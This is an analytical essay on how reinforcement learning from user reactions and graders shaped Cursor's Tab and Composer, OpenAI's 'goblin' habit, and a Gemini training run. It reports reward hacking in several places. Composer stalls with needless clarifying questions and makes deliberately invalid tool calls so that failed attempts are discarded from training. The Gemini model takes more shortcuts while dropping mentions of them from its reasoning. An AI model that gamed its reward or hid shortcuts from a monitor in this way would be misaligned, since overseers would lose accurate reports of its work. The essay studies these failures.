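Tab, a feature of Cursor's editor, predicts a programmer's next change and displays it as a suggestion. The programmer can accept it by pressing a key or reject it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor trained Tab on these verdicts. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

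$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that increase is relative to the old rate, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. Nearly all of the net reduction would then be in rejected suggestions.

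Part of Cursor's goal was to show fewer suggestions, and a programmer's acceptance or rejection is direct feedback on the decision to show one. It is less informative about the code. When a programmer rejects five lines because of one wrong name, the penalty covers all five. The published figures don't separate the effect of writing better code from the effect of withholding suggestions that would have been rejected. Cursor could have separated them by hiding the old model's least promising suggestions until it also showed 21% fewer, then comparing the two models. GitHub's Copilot reportedly used a filter of this kind, which hid any suggestion that scored below 15%, but Cursor chose to change the model itself.

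Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does longer jobs that involve reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains it on what users do after it responds. Programs convert these reactions into rewards, and an updated model can reach users about five hours later. In an A/B test, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%.

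The A/B test measures the effect of the whole update but doesn't isolate the cause. Faster responses alone might have reduced complaints. Edits can also last longer even if the code hasn't improved. Suppose an agent makes 80 easy edits, of which 90% last, and 20 risky ones, of which half last, so 82% last overall. If the agent skips ten of the risky edits, the share rises to 86%, although it writes no better code and leaves more work undone.

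At one point, Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalized further questions. The share of responses with edits dropped steeply until Cursor's monitoring showed the drop and Cursor changed the reward.

The other bad behavior came from how Cursor filtered its training data. Cursor discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Failed attempts with valid calls brought penalties, whereas an invalid call removed the whole attempt from training. Lowering the probability of some responses raises that of others, so these penalties alone would have been enough to make invalid calls more common. Cursor began counting invalid calls as failures,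 but its account doesn't include rates from before and after the change.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when real users are involved, because people who need working code are less likely than a benchmark to let them pass. The fall in dissatisfied messages fits that argument, but the broken calls fit it less well, because Cursor threw away the examples containing any annoyance they caused. In both habits, the model exploited the program that turned reactions into rewards, and even perfectly explained complaints would not have prevented either one.

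Composer now usually gets a reaction within an hour. For longer tasks, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become "less frequent but also crisper", because users will judge a complete outcome rather than a single edit. They are probably right that a finished program is easier to judge than a fragment, but the verdict then covers many more decisions, which makes it harder to tell where the work went wrong.

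A later post, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, describes credit assignment as a growing problem for runs of hundreds of thousands of tokens. One call to a tool that doesn't exist, among hundreds of valid calls, hardly affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a short hint just before the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and measures how the model's probabilities change. Suppose the hint lowers the probability of the nonexistent tool from 0.6 to 0.05 and raises that of a real one from 0.3 to 0.85. Cursor then trains the model towards 0.05 and 0.85 without the hint, at that turn only.

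The hints come from Cursor, not from users, and someone or something has to find the faulty turn first. When a tool is missing, an error message identifies the turn. Cursor also used hints to improve how Composer communicates, but no comparable signal marks a confusing explanation. The post doesn't compare versions with and without hints, and Composer 2.5 also trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks as its predecessor, so its overall improvement isn't evidence that the hints in particular helped.

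### Goblins

Credit can be misplaced as well as blame, because a reward for a whole response can make its pointless passages more likely. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which the pointless passages were easy to count.

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI found the increase while investigating complaints that the model was overfamiliar, because a safety researcher who had noticed the word a few times asked for it to be included in the investigation. The word became even more common with GPT-5.4, and its use was concentrated in an optional personality called "Nerdy". That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

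This showed where the habit appeared but not what caused it, since the instructions for the personality asked for playful language and might have produced goblins on their own. OpenAI therefore took responses the model had written during reinforcement learning and, for each task, compared the scores of those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of those that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to responses that contained these words.

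Comparing responses to the same task rules out the task's subject as the cause of a difference in their scores. A question about fantasy games invites both goblins and playfulness, so across different tasks, responses that mention goblins could score higher even if the reward didn't depend on them. A comparative rejection has the same advantage over a lone thumbs-down.

The response with the goblin may also have had better jokes, however, and those may have raised its reward. OpenAI could check by replacing only "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the response again. Its account reports no such test. It also omits the number of datasets and the size of the preference in each, so it is hard to tell how strongly the reward favoured the word.

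The goblins could have multiplied in either case. Soubki and colleagues show that the change in how common a trait is after one training step follows an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation:

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here *s* is 1 for a response with the trait and 0 for one without it, *T* is the average of *s*, and ω is the factor by which training changes a response's probability. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when ω is higher on average for responses with the trait than for the others. Suppose 10% of responses mention goblins, and one training step makes them 1.18 times as likely and all others 0.98 times as likely. The covariance is 0.018, so the share of responses that mention goblins rises to 11.8%.

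The result is the same whether the reward favoured goblins or only the jokes that appeared with them. The equation can therefore track a habit as it spreads, but it can't show what the grader responded to. It also doesn't predict later steps, because the covariance changes as the model changes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

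OpenAI applied the reward only when the model used the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI then used some of the model's responses as examples for later models to imitate. A search of GPT-5.5's training data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though ChatGPT never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5.

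OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company instructed it to avoid goblins in the coding agent Codex. The habit may have spread directly from the Nerdy training, or later models may have picked it up from examples. Both probably contributed. Measuring how much each contributed would require training one model without the reward and another without the examples. OpenAI changed both, and its account doesn't cover any model trained entirely after these changes.

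### A penalty that reached the reasoning

The last case has the clearest control, though it involves no users and no commercial product. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. A shortcut here is a way to score well without doing the task properly.

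Suppose the lease chatbot's reasoning includes the sentence "I haven't seen the lease, so I'll make up a clause number". A grader that reads it will penalize the response. The chatbot can avoid the next penalty by not inventing a clause number, or by inventing one without admitting it in its reasoning. A single score for the reasoning and answer together rewards both changes, and leaving out the admission may be easier to learn.

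Google later analysed the run to see what the penalty had done. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

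If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, and those it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The shortcut vocabulary fell much more, by 61%, so the model probably also wrote less about each shortcut, or stopped discussing ones it didn't take. Someone monitoring only the vocabulary would have thought the penalty was working.

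In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, so the penalty probably caused the model's silence about them. The accounts of GPT-4o and the goblins lack such a control. The comparison is weaker evidence about the 26% rise because it measured how often the model mentioned shortcuts, not how often it took them. Google's remedy is to avoid penalizing what its models write in their reasoning. Penalizing only the answer can still teach a model to hide shortcuts better, but it no longer directly punishes the model for disclosing them in its reasoning.
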